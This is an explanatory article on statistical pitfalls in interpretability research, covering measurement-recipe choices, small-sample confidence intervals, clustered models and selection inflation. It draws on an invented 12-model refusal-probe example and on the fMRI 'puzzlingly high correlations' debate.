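# Testing whether a small-sample correlation in interpretability research survives other measurement choices

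## The correlation claim and the measurement choices behind it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, especially large language models, which generate text. Researchers often take several models, compute a number from each model's internals, score its behaviour, and report that the two rise and fall together. The number from the internals is the predictor, the behaviour score is the outcome, and the correlation coefficient behind the study's main claim is the headline correlation.

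In an invented example, a team studies 12 language models from 4 families. A family is a group of models that one developer built with much the same architecture and training data. The outcome is a behaviour score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The team computes its predictor at the last token of the prompt and finds that it correlates with the outcome at r = 0.78. A colleague recomputes the predictor at the same layer, but averages over the model's response, and finds r = 0.35. The two versions of the predictor correlate with each other at r = 0.50.

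The two calculations used the same models, the same outcome and the same idea for the predictor. They differed in the recipe, the full set of choices that turns a model's activations into one number. In a straight-line fit, the predictor accounts for about 61% of the variance in the outcome under one recipe and 12% under the other (the squares of 0.78 and 0.35). The team may have found a property of the models that predicts their behaviour, or something that appears only under one way of measuring them.

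### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum, which is called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further calculation on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

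The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. A model with 24 layers produces 1,200 residual-stream vectors from a 50-token prompt before it generates any of its answer.

A linear probe reduces one such vector to a score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a probe as a direction w in the space of the activation h, and its score as the dot product w·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, w = (0.6, 0.8) gives the activation h = (3, 1) a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Researchers find w from labelled examples, so that texts with the concept score high and texts without it score low. If the scores separate the two groups well, the activations contain the information in linear form, but this does not show that the model uses that direction to produce its behaviour. In all three models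 that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the output when they added it to the activations.

### One predictor, from prompt to number

Suppose the invented team wants a predictor of refusal. It needs a probe set, which is the set of labelled examples on which it will compute the internal measure. It could write matched harmful and harmless requests, collect real user messages, or translate someone else's list. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, built their probe set for sentiment from pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. For Hausa and Yoruba they had four versions, each a plausible probe set for the same concept: texts by native writers, human translations from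 English, machine translations, and native texts translated into English and back.

The next choice is which token position to read. Researchers often use the last prompt token because attention only looks backwards, so it is the only position in the prompt whose activation can draw on the whole prompt. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "decision-point activation" for the reading just before the answer. Researchers can also read the last token of the response, or all of the response. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent being tested, took one probe score at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the response. The prompt's format also affects what the last token is. Sadeghi and Becker fed their models raw text, so the last token belonged to the text itself. In a chat format, the last prompt token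 is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn.

If more than one token counts, the team has to pool them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two decisions, with a mask that fixes which tokens count and a pooling rule that combines them. Mean pooling averages over the tokens. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors and then scores the result, or scores every token and then averages, as in the formula in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026):

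(1/n) Σ w·hₜ = w·((1/n) Σ hₜ)

The order of averaging and scoring does matter if the score also divides by the length of the vector it is applied to, as cosine similarity does, because the average of the tokens' scores then generally differs from the score of their average vector. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension, and attention pooling weights each token by an amount learned from data. Even "the mean of all tokens" is ambiguous, since Said and colleagues included the special tokens that the tokenizer adds to a text, and others may leave them out.

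No pooling rule has performed best on every task and dataset. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores texts for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two. In a post on attention probes, the research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling generally did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Yet published work on steering models through their activations typically uses one rule without trying the others, as Agarwal (2026) observes in *PoolBench*.

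Researchers can choose from dozens of layers, and models differ in depth, so "layer 14" does not mean the same thing in each model. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to use a layer at about 0.44 of the model's depth, which was layer 14 of 32 in two models and 21 of 48 in the third. *Tracing Psychometric Inference* chose layers after the fact. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used whichever layer gave the highest value in each of 11 models. That peak falls at a relative depth of 0.021 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost at the start of the network, and at 0.560 in the 7-billion-parameter one, past the middle. The two readings may not measure the same thing.

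Raw activations also differ greatly in size across layers and models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average residual-stream vector length grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 8.8-fold in Llama over the five layers studied, and that at any layer it was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. A team that compares raw scores across such models would mostly be comparing scale. To avoid this, it can divide each vector by its length, standardise every dimension, subtract the mean activation, or use a measure that ignores scale.

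The formula for the direction is another measurement choice. The simplest is the difference in means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation on harmful requests and μ₀ the average on harmless ones. The Fisher discriminant, w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, corrects this for the spread of examples within each class, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. For example, suppose Δμ = (2, 1), with a within-class variance of 4 along the first dimension, 1 along the second, and no covariance. The difference in means then points mostly along the first dimension, while the Fisher direction, (0.5, 1), points mostly along the second. Logistic regression and principal components give further variants. In Agarwal's benchmark, switching from the difference in means to another formula changed detection AUROC by 0.15, compared with 0.016 for the choice of pooling rule. AUROC is the probability that a random positive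 example outscores a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The benchmark tests concept detection within a model, so it doesn't measure how much a correlation across models would change.

Finally, the team must reduce each model's prompt scores to one number. It could use the mean score on harmful requests, the gap between the mean scores on harmful and harmless requests, or the AUROC. These can rank the models differently. For example, a model with a wide gap between the means may also have widely spread scores, which can lower its AUROC.

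In the invented example, each model has 24 layers and the team has 4 rules for which tokens to read and how to combine them, which gives 24 × 4 = 96 possible recipes if everything else is fixed. If the team can also choose among 3 formulas, 2 normalisations and 2 probe sets, there are 96 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,152. The count matters even if the team doesn't run every recipe, because a team that could have chosen any of 96 recipes and reports the best one will tend to report too high a correlation.

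Researchers cannot always check these choices one at a time, because the effect of one, such as normalisation, can depend on another, such as pooling. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) computed an overlap index from 0 to 1 that reflects how often an activation's nearest neighbours come from a different language. Subtracting the mean activation shifted a model's index by at most 0.010 when they computed it on single tokens, but by up to 0.127 when they computed it on sentence averages.

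### Two correlation coefficients

With one predictor value x and one outcome y for each model, Pearson's coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, applies the same formula after replacing each model's value with its rank.

Pearson's r suits a claim that a given change in the predictor goes with a given change in the outcome, when both scales mean the same thing in every model. In a small sample, a single outlier can change it greatly. Suppose the predictor and outcome are uncorrelated across 11 models, and a twelfth model lies six standard deviations above the others' mean on both. Pearson's r jumps to 0.75. Spearman's ρ, which uses only ranks, comes to about 0.23 if the ranks of the other 11 models are also uncorrelated. The scale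 of activations differs so much between models that predictors built from them can often support only a claim about order, and then Spearman is the better choice. However, it discards information about distances, and with 12 models a few swapped ranks can still change it considerably. Because the choice of coefficient is another option in the analysis, the team should make it before seeing which one is higher.

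### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is what each point in the scatter plot stands for. In the invented example, each point is a model, so the sample size is 12 no matter how many prompts the team ran. Running more prompts does help, by making the measurements of each model's predictor and outcome more precise.

Suppose the team ran 1,000 prompts per model and someone enters the data as 12,000 rows, each repeating its model's predictor and outcome. The correlation is still 0.78, but standard software now takes n to be 12,000 and returns a standard error more than 30 times too small. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + ICC × (m − 1), where m is the number of rows per unit and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the rows within a unit are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this correction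 to model evaluation. In the example, each model's rows are identical, so the ICC is 1, the design effect is 1,000, and the 12,000 rows count as 12 observations. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the gap can be large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists one measurement with 670 rows and 52 independent units.

The effective sample size may be below 12. Models in a family share architecture, data and tokenizer, and if families differ in both predictor and outcome, the correlation across models may only reflect differences between a few developers. Holmström and colleagues found a correlation of ρ = 0.90 between their overlap index and how well 21 models transferred a skill learned in English to other languages. They put the effective sample size for comparisons between their five families "closer to five". By the same reasoning, the invented panel's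 effective sample size is 4.

Changing the unit of analysis changes the question a study answers. Holmström and colleagues also looked at 189 points, one for each combination of 21 models and 9 languages. They computed a separate correlation across the languages within each model, and it was positive in 20 of the 21. This is evidence that languages with more overlap transfer better within a given model, but the comparison between models still has only 21 points. Similarly, Said and colleagues tested four models on three languages, but adding models did not increase the number of languages they could compare.

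### Three claims of different strength

A headline correlation of 0.78 can support different claims, and much of the disagreement over results like the invented one comes from confusing those claims.

The most modest claim is that the internals correlate with the outcome under at least one recipe. Because this claim covers the whole grid, the team must report how many recipes it tried and show that the best of the 96 beats the best result that chance would produce in as many attempts. Such a result is a reasonable basis for further work, but it is little help in forecasting a new model's behaviour because it does not establish which recipe to use.

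A more useful claim is that the predictor forecasts refusal when read at the last prompt token, at a specified layer, with a specified probe set and formula. To test it, the team fixes this recipe in writing and then applies it to models that weren't used to choose it, preferably from other families. If the correlation holds in those models, r = 0.35 for the response average does not refute the claim. But the claim has to include the recipe, which "the refusal direction predicts refusal" leaves out.

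That shorter sentence makes the strongest claim, that the predictor works with any recipe a reasonable researcher might choose. Supporting it requires results from across that range of recipes, reported in full, and the coefficient of 0.35 is direct evidence against it. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because with 12 models the confidence intervals around both coefficients are wide.

Holmström and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. Their correlation was 0.90 when they took the highest layer in each model, 0.88 when they averaged over layers, and 0.93 when they computed the index on sentence averages. They did not systematically vary how many neighbours the index counts, so their results support the claim only for the choices they did vary. A null result also needs to be checked under several measurement choices. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probe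 score had almost no relation to a judge's rating of whether the model voiced its awareness of being tested. This held in all six models, both at the end of the prompt and at the end of the response. If the researchers had tested only the end of the prompt, they could have found no relation because they read the activations in the wrong place.

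## What a correlation across a dozen models can and cannot show

Suppose the invented team had fixed its recipe (the last prompt token, one layer, one probe set and one formula) before looking at any outcomes. This would avoid the further inflation that comes from searching over 96 recipes, but 12 models would still be too few to show much about the size of the correlation. The correlation is likely to be positive if each model counts as a separate observation, but even its sign is uncertain if models from the same family closely resemble each other.

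### The interval around 0.78

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the true correlation, so the team first has to define that correlation. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend defining a true effect as the value that an infinitely large sample would give, which requires imagining a population to sample from. Such a population is harder to imagine for language models than for people, because there are few developers and the 12 models in a study are often the ones that the team could download and run. The interval below rests on the generous assumption that the models are a random draw from a larger population of similar models.

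Adding and subtracting a margin from r directly works badly near the ends of the scale. If the true correlation is 0.78, a sample can come out far below it but at most 0.22 above, so the errors are lopsided. The usual remedy, which Bishara and Hittner (2016), in *Confidence intervals for correlations when data are not normal*, set out step by step, is Fisher's transformation. It stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so that the errors become roughly normal and have about the same spread whatever the true correlation is. For r = 0.78 and n = 12:

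z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.78/0.22) = 1.045

standard error of z = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√9 = 0.333

95% limits for z = 1.045 ± 1.96 × 0.333 = 0.392 and 1.699

Converting each limit back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval from 0.37 to 0.94. The predictor could therefore explain anywhere from 14% to 87% of the variance in refusal between models. With 50 independent models, the same coefficient would have an interval from 0.64 to 0.87.

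Another way to judge how many models are enough is to track how the correlation changes as cases are added. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) illustrates this with a questionnaire study in which a correlation was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated 100,000 such sequences for each of several true correlations and recorded the sample size after which the estimate stayed within a set distance of the true value. With a tolerance of 0.10 and 80% confidence, this took 212 cases for a true correlation of 0.30 and 65 for a true correlation of 0.70. Widening the tolerance to 0.20 reduces the second figure to 20, which is also the smallest sample in the simulation, so a panel of 12 models is smaller than any sample they examined.

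The paper stated that the tolerance applied to Fisher's z. According to the corrected code, which nicebread published as *corEvol*, a misplaced parenthesis in their original code applied it to r itself. On the z scale, a tolerance of 0.10 requires about 260 cases, whatever the true correlation. In their correction to the paper, they defend the r scale as the better choice, and the published figures are correct on that scale.

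### Heavy tails and the bootstrap

Fisher's interval requires independent observations and a bivariate normal distribution, in which the points form an elliptical cloud that thins out quickly in every direction. Data on language models can easily violate normality. Predictors built from raw activations can take extreme values in one or two models, and a refusal rate must lie between 0 and 1, so models tend to bunch at one end.

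Heavy tails make outliers more common, and r then varies more from sample to sample than 1/√(n − 3) implies. Bishara and Hittner simulated 920 combinations of distribution shape, sample size and true correlation, and in the worst case a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 68% of the time. Larger samples did not fix this, and made it worse when the true correlation was not zero. The problem appeared when both variables were non-normal. A sample skewness of at least 1 in either direction, or an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of at least 2, was a useful warning sign. But a sample of 12 points limits how large these values can be, so lower values are only weak evidence that the interval is reliable.

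The bootstrap avoids the normality assumption. The team draws a sample of 12 from its 12 models with replacement, recomputes r, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the values as its interval. On average, a sample contains fewer than 8 different models, and any given model is missing from about 35% of the samples. If the correlation depends on one model, the values of r have a long lower tail or a second cluster, which Fisher's formula cannot produce.

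The bootstrap cannot supply models that the team did not sample. If one model in 30 has an extreme predictor value, most panels of 12 will not include one. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found that the bootstrap performed acceptably when one of the two variables was normally distributed, but needed more than 200 cases when neither was. In Bishara and Hittner's simulations, the ordinary bootstrap gave the shortest intervals, which contained the true correlation too rarely. A variant that resamples from all n² pairings of the two variables, adjusted to preserve the observed correlation, did better, but its intervals were often too long.

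The two methods that held up in all 920 scenarios both discard the original scale of the data. One is Spearman's rank correlation. The other replaces each value with the normal score for its rank, Φ⁻¹((rank − ½)/n), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, and then applies Fisher's formula. With 12 models, the highest value becomes 1.73 however extreme it was.

### Exaggeration after a significance filter

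With n = 12 models, a correlation is significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test only if it is above about 0.58 or below about −0.58. This threshold follows from t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), which must exceed 2.23 in absolute value with 10 degrees of freedom. If the true correlation is 0.30 and a team publishes only significant results, any positive correlation it publishes will be at least 1.9 times the true value, because smaller estimates, including the accurate ones, go unpublished.

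Gelman and Carlin turned this into a general calculation. They take a plausible true effect and the study's standard error, imagine repeating the study many times, and keep only the repetitions that reach significance. The average size of those estimates divided by the true effect is the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude). The share with the wrong sign is the Type S error rate. *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results* calculates both for Pearson's r.

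With 12 independent models and normally distributed data, a true correlation of 0.30 reaches significance in about 16% of studies. The significant estimates average about 0.67, an exaggeration ratio of 2.2. The ratio falls to 1.4 for a true correlation of 0.50, where significant estimates average 0.70, and to 1.1 for a true correlation of 0.70. For a true correlation of 0.10, the ratio is 6.6 and one significant result in five has the wrong sign. Because the average significant estimate rises only from 0.66 to 0.76 as the true correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.70, a reader who sees only significant results from panels of this size learns very little about the true correlation.

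The true correlation could still be 0.30, even though the invented interval of 0.37 to 0.94 excludes it. The 95% guarantee applies to all studies taken together, whether or not they reach significance. If the true correlation were 0.30, nearly one in five of the significant results would have an interval that excludes it.

The hard part is choosing the plausible true value. Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. A calculation that starts from the observed 0.78 would give about 90% power and almost no exaggeration, because it assumes the suspect estimate is true. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people found that the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that even a 1-point difference was implausibly large. If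 the true difference had been 1 point, a significant result would have overstated it about eightfold on average. Interpretability researchers have no comparable body of earlier measurements for most predictors, so a team can do little better than report the exaggeration for a range of values.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, objects to this framework. He considers Type S error conceptually incoherent and thinks researchers would learn about inflation better from critical effect sizes, the smallest estimates that can reach significance. Gelman answers that the calculations are meant to show what selecting on significance does, and that he seldom needs them in his own applied work because he seldom selects that way. They disagree about how to teach and use the idea, but neither disputes that selection inflates estimates. For 12 models, the critical effect size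 of 0.58 is enough to show most of the problem, since any significant estimate of a smaller true correlation must be inflated.

Brain imaging research shows how small samples can distort a whole literature. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total to study correlations between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability. In the main sample of 3,928 people, the median correlation was 0.01 in absolute size and the largest that replicated was 0.16, although smaller studies had often reported values above 0.2. In samples of 25, close to the median size in the field, the 99% interval was r ± 0.52, so two samples could support opposite conclusions about the same association. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant associations were overestimated by at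 least a factor of two. Stricter significance thresholds increased the inflation because only the most exaggerated estimates could pass them.

These findings do not show that correlations across language models are equally small. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) accepted the conclusion for single brain measures but found that models combining many measures could replicate with 75 to 500 people for five of six traits, provided the models were tested on people not used to fit them. In their view, the required sample depends mainly on the size of the true effect. By that argument, 12 models could be enough, since a true correlation of 0.80 would reach significance more than 90% of the time. But the team doesn't know whether the true correlation is that large, and the published correlations it might use to judge have passed through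 the same filter. The problem of sampling error carries over from brain imaging without any assumption about effect size. With 12 independent cases and no true correlation, 99% of sample correlations would fall within about ±0.70.

### Related models and related prompts

Models in the same family resemble each other, which lowers the effective sample size. We can roughly estimate the reduction for the invented panel, which has 4 families of 3 models.

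Standardise both variables and suppose that they are truly unrelated. The sample correlation is then close to the average of the products xᵢyᵢ, and its variance is (1/n²) times the sum, over all pairs of models i and j, of corr(xᵢ, xⱼ) × corr(yᵢ, yⱼ). A model paired with itself contributes 1. Two models from different families contribute 0. Two models from the same family contribute the product of the within-family correlations, which are the intraclass correlations of the predictor and the outcome. With m models per family, each model has m − 1 relatives, so the variance is 1/n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICCₓ × ICCᵧ. The effective sample size is therefore

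n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICCₓ × ICCᵧ]

If both variables have a within-family correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size is 12/(1 + 2 × 0.49) = 6.1, or about 6 models. Using 6 in Fisher's formula raises the standard error from 0.333 to 0.577. The interval then widens to between −0.09 and 0.97, so the correlation of 0.78 is no longer distinguishable from zero.

This formula multiplies two intraclass correlations, whereas the design effect for an average uses only one, because clustering reduces the effective sample size for a correlation only when both variables cluster. If families differ in the predictor but refusal varies as much within families as between them, the product is near zero and the 12 models still count as about 12. If models in the same family are identical on both variables, the formula gives an effective sample size of 4, the number of families.

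The calculation assumes that families are equal in size, that models in different families do not resemble each other, and that models resemble each other to the same degree within every family. The last two assumptions are doubtful when one developer trains on another's outputs or when two developers use much the same web data. The variance strictly applies only when the true correlation is zero, so using n_eff in an interval around 0.78 is an approximation. The largest uncertainty is in the 0.7, because 4 families are far too few to estimate it well. Reporting intervals for a range of values is therefore more honest than reporting a single corrected interval. At 0.5 the panel counts as 8 models and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.96, while at 0.9 it counts as fewer than 5 and the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.99.

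Bootstrapping does not solve this problem. To account for the families, the team would have to resample whole families instead of single models, and there are only 35 distinct ways to draw 4 families from 4 with replacement.

Prompts can be related too, which makes each model's score less precise. Suppose the team's 1,000 prompts are 20 variants of each of 50 templates, and variants of a template have an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so each model's score is about as precise as one from 149 unrelated prompts. But the unit of analysis is still the model, so an interval from resampling prompts reflects only how well the team measured these 12 models. It can be very narrow even though the correlation in a new set of models remains unknown.

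A more harmful form of dependence arises when the team computes the predictor and the outcome on the same prompts. If some of the templates happened to be in a model's training data, both its internal activations and its answers may be unusual on those templates. The errors in the two measurements then go in the same direction and can create a correlation by themselves. The team can prevent this by computing the predictor on some templates and the outcome on others, keeping all variants of a template in the same group.

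### Leaving models out, ranking them and controlling for size

Several routine checks can show whether a correlation depends on one model, one family or a third variable. Each check makes the estimate less precise, and an estimate from 12 models is already imprecise. The table shows how much precision the estimate loses under each check for the invented result, assuming the coefficient stays at 0.78 and the models are otherwise independent.

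| Check | Standard error of z | 95% interval | Smallest coefficient with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 12 models | 0.333 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation | 0.343 | 0.36 to 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Leave out one model | 0.354 | 0.34 to 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Control for model size | 0.354 | 0.34 to 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Leave out one family | 0.408 | 0.24 to 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Control for family | 0.408 | 0.24 to 0.95 | 0.67 |
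| Control for family and size | 0.447 | 0.17 to 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Correlate the 4 family averages | 1.000 | −0.72 to 0.99 | 0.95 |

Leaving out one model at a time gives 12 coefficients, and the lowest is the one to look at. Its value follows from the position of the omitted model. If that model lies a standard deviations from the mean on the predictor and b on the outcome (with n as the divisor in the standard deviation), the correlation without it is

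r₋ᵢ = [r − ab/(n − 1)] / √{[1 − a²/(n − 1)] × [1 − b²/(n − 1)]}

Removing a model that is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on both measures lowers r from 0.78 to 0.49, which is no longer significant with 11 models. Removing one at 2 standard deviations lowers it to 0.65. Such a model may be valid, and its influence alone is not a reason to exclude it. But the claim then depends on that model, and the most useful next step is to find others like it. If all 12 leave-one-out coefficients stay close to 0.78, the correlation doesn't depend on any single model. This shows little more, because any two of the reduced panels share 10 of their 11 models.

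Leaving out a whole family is a stricter test. If the correlation disappears without one developer's models, the original result was mostly a contrast between that developer and the rest, and anything else distinctive about its training could explain it. A related check controls for family by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores, which shows whether the predictor also orders the models within a family. The 4 family averages are too few to settle whether the correlation holds between families, because it would have to reach 0.95 to be significant.

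The rank correlation takes almost no extra work to compute. If it is far below Pearson's r, then probably either one or two outlying models are raising r or the relationship is strong only at one end of the scale. The rank correlation doesn't correct for related models or a shared cause, since those affect ranks as well.

Model size is the most obvious shared cause. Larger models may separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly in their activations, and they may also refuse more reliably because of better training, with no direct link between the two. The partial correlation removes the part of each variable that size predicts in a straight line, usually with size as the logarithm of the number of parameters:

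r_xy·s = (r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √[(1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that size correlates at 0.6 with the predictor and at 0.7 with refusal. The partial correlation is (0.78 − 0.42)/√(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.89. If both correlations with size are 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.39, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.80. Losing one degree of freedom has little effect, as the table shows. The correlation weakens and the interval widens mostly because of the overlap with size, which leaves little variation in the predictor that size does not already explain.

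A partial correlation near zero after controlling for model size has two possible explanations. Size may affect both variables separately, in which case the predictor merely tracks parameter count. Or greater size may produce a clearer internal representation of harm, which then leads to more refusals, in which case controlling for size removes the effect the team was looking for. The correlations are the same in both cases. A partial correlation well away from zero doesn't fully rule out size as an explanation either, because parameter count is only a proxy for what larger models gain from training, and its effect may not be linear. Comparing models of nearly equal size from different families would avoid assuming linearity, but a panel of 12 is likely to contain only a few such pairs.

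## How picking the best recipe inflates a correlation, and how to correct for it

If the invented team had fixed one recipe in advance, its correlation of 0.78 across 12 models would have a p-value of about 0.0028. If the predictor had no relation to refusal and the models were independent, about 3 studies in 1,000 would produce a correlation at least that far from zero.

But the team had 96 recipes available. If it tried them all and reported the highest correlation, what matters is how often the best of 96 would reach 0.78 by chance. With k independent recipes, all of them fall short with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the corrected p-value is

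p_corrected = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For 20 recipes this gives 1 − 0.9972²⁰ ≈ 0.05, and for 96 it gives about 0.24. So if no relationship existed, about one in four teams that searched 96 independent recipes would still find a correlation of at least 0.78 in absolute value. The largest of the 96 correlations, in absolute value, would typically be about 0.73, and it would exceed 0.85 in one search out of 20.

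Picking the best recipe inflates real correlations too. If every recipe had a true correlation of 0.30 with refusal and their errors were independent, the best of 96 would typically show a correlation near 0.81.

Real recipes are not independent. Each layer only adds to the activations of the layer before it, so predictors from neighbouring layers tend to rank the models similarly. If two recipes give identical predictors, trying the second gives no extra chance of a lucky result. Across many random shuffles of the outcomes, the correlations that two recipes produce are themselves correlated, exactly as strongly as the two predictors are (0.50 in the invented example).

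The corrected p-value therefore lies between 0.003, if all 96 recipes gave the same predictor, and 0.24, if all 96 were independent. A grid that behaved like 15 independent recipes would give 0.04. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of recipes, gives 0.27. It is safe however the recipes overlap, but it can be far too strict. The team cannot tell where its own grid falls in this range by counting recipes.

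### How brain imaging met the same problem

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and one scan covers 40,000 to 500,000 of them. In the 2000s, researchers often correlated each voxel's activity with a personality or emotion score across one or two dozen people. Each person corresponds to one of the team's models, each voxel to one of its recipes, and the personality score to refusal.

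Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that many of the published correlations were too high to be credible. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation one should expect to observe:

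r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. Vul and colleagues generously assumed reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, which would limit the observed correlation to about 0.74 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Yet many correlations in the 55 articles they collected were above 0.74.

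They then asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations. Of the 53 groups that answered, 28 had selected voxels that correlated strongly with the behavioural score, then reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data. Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on simulated noise with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. The selected voxels produced very high correlations and a neat scatter plot in which no outlier seemed to account for the result. They also searched 3,315 New York stocks over 10 trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. A tidy scatter plot of 12 models is equally weak evidence if the team chose its recipe because it produced a tidy plot.

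Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, described the general error of using the same data to choose a measurement and to estimate how well it works. They found at least one such circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

In one demonstration, researchers tried to decode from brain activity which kind of object people were looking at and which judgement they were making about it. When the researchers selected voxels using all the data, they could decode both with more than 90% accuracy, even though they then trained and tested the decoder on separate data. The same analysis of random numbers gave equally good results. When they selected voxels using only the training data, accuracy fell to about 75% for objects and to chance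 for judgements. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect for objects and produced a false one for judgements, and its results gave no way to tell them apart.

Correcting for multiple tests during selection does not protect later analyses of the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They located the region by searching for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a valid correction for multiple tests, and then tested A against B in the same data. The second test was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected 5 or so, because the search had favoured voxels whose noise raised their response to A.

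A team can make the same mistake when it claims that a predictor is specific to one behaviour. If it picks the recipe that best predicts refusal and then finds a weaker correlation with flattery, some of the gap comes from the selection. Vul and colleagues found this pattern in a study of jealousy, where activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. The invented comparison between 0.78 and 0.35 has the same weakness if the team searched for the first recipe and its colleague tried the second without searching.

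Circular analysis can happen without a formal grid search. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts splitting a sample into subgroups or removing "outliers" as circular when researchers decide to do so after seeing how it affects the result. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites a brain-wave study in which researchers chose the time windows after inspecting the differences between conditions, which is much like choosing a token position after seeing the correlations. The paper adds that researchers often alternate between plotting and testing for months, until they no longer know which came first. Such a team may sincerely believe that it used only one recipe.

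### What the critics of Vul and colleagues disputed

The dispute that followed was mostly about what researchers may conclude from a search. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the criticism overstated and said their field already knew it had to account for multiple tests.

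Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, accepted that a properly corrected search can establish that some correlation exists. They objected to the reported sizes, and noted that no commentator had denied that these were inflated. Lieberman and colleagues had answered that the coefficients were only descriptive. But one of the studies had compared a brain measure with a questionnaire and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much variance (74% against 16%), even though only the brain measure had come from a search. An interpretability team would make the same unfair comparison if it set the best of 96 internal predictors against a single behavioural baseline.

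The critics also argued that the simulation with 10 people exaggerated the danger, because the surveyed studies had 18 people on average, and noise rarely produces a correlation of 0.8 in a sample that large. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had only 12 people on average, and none had more than 16. The invented panel is the same size as those studies.

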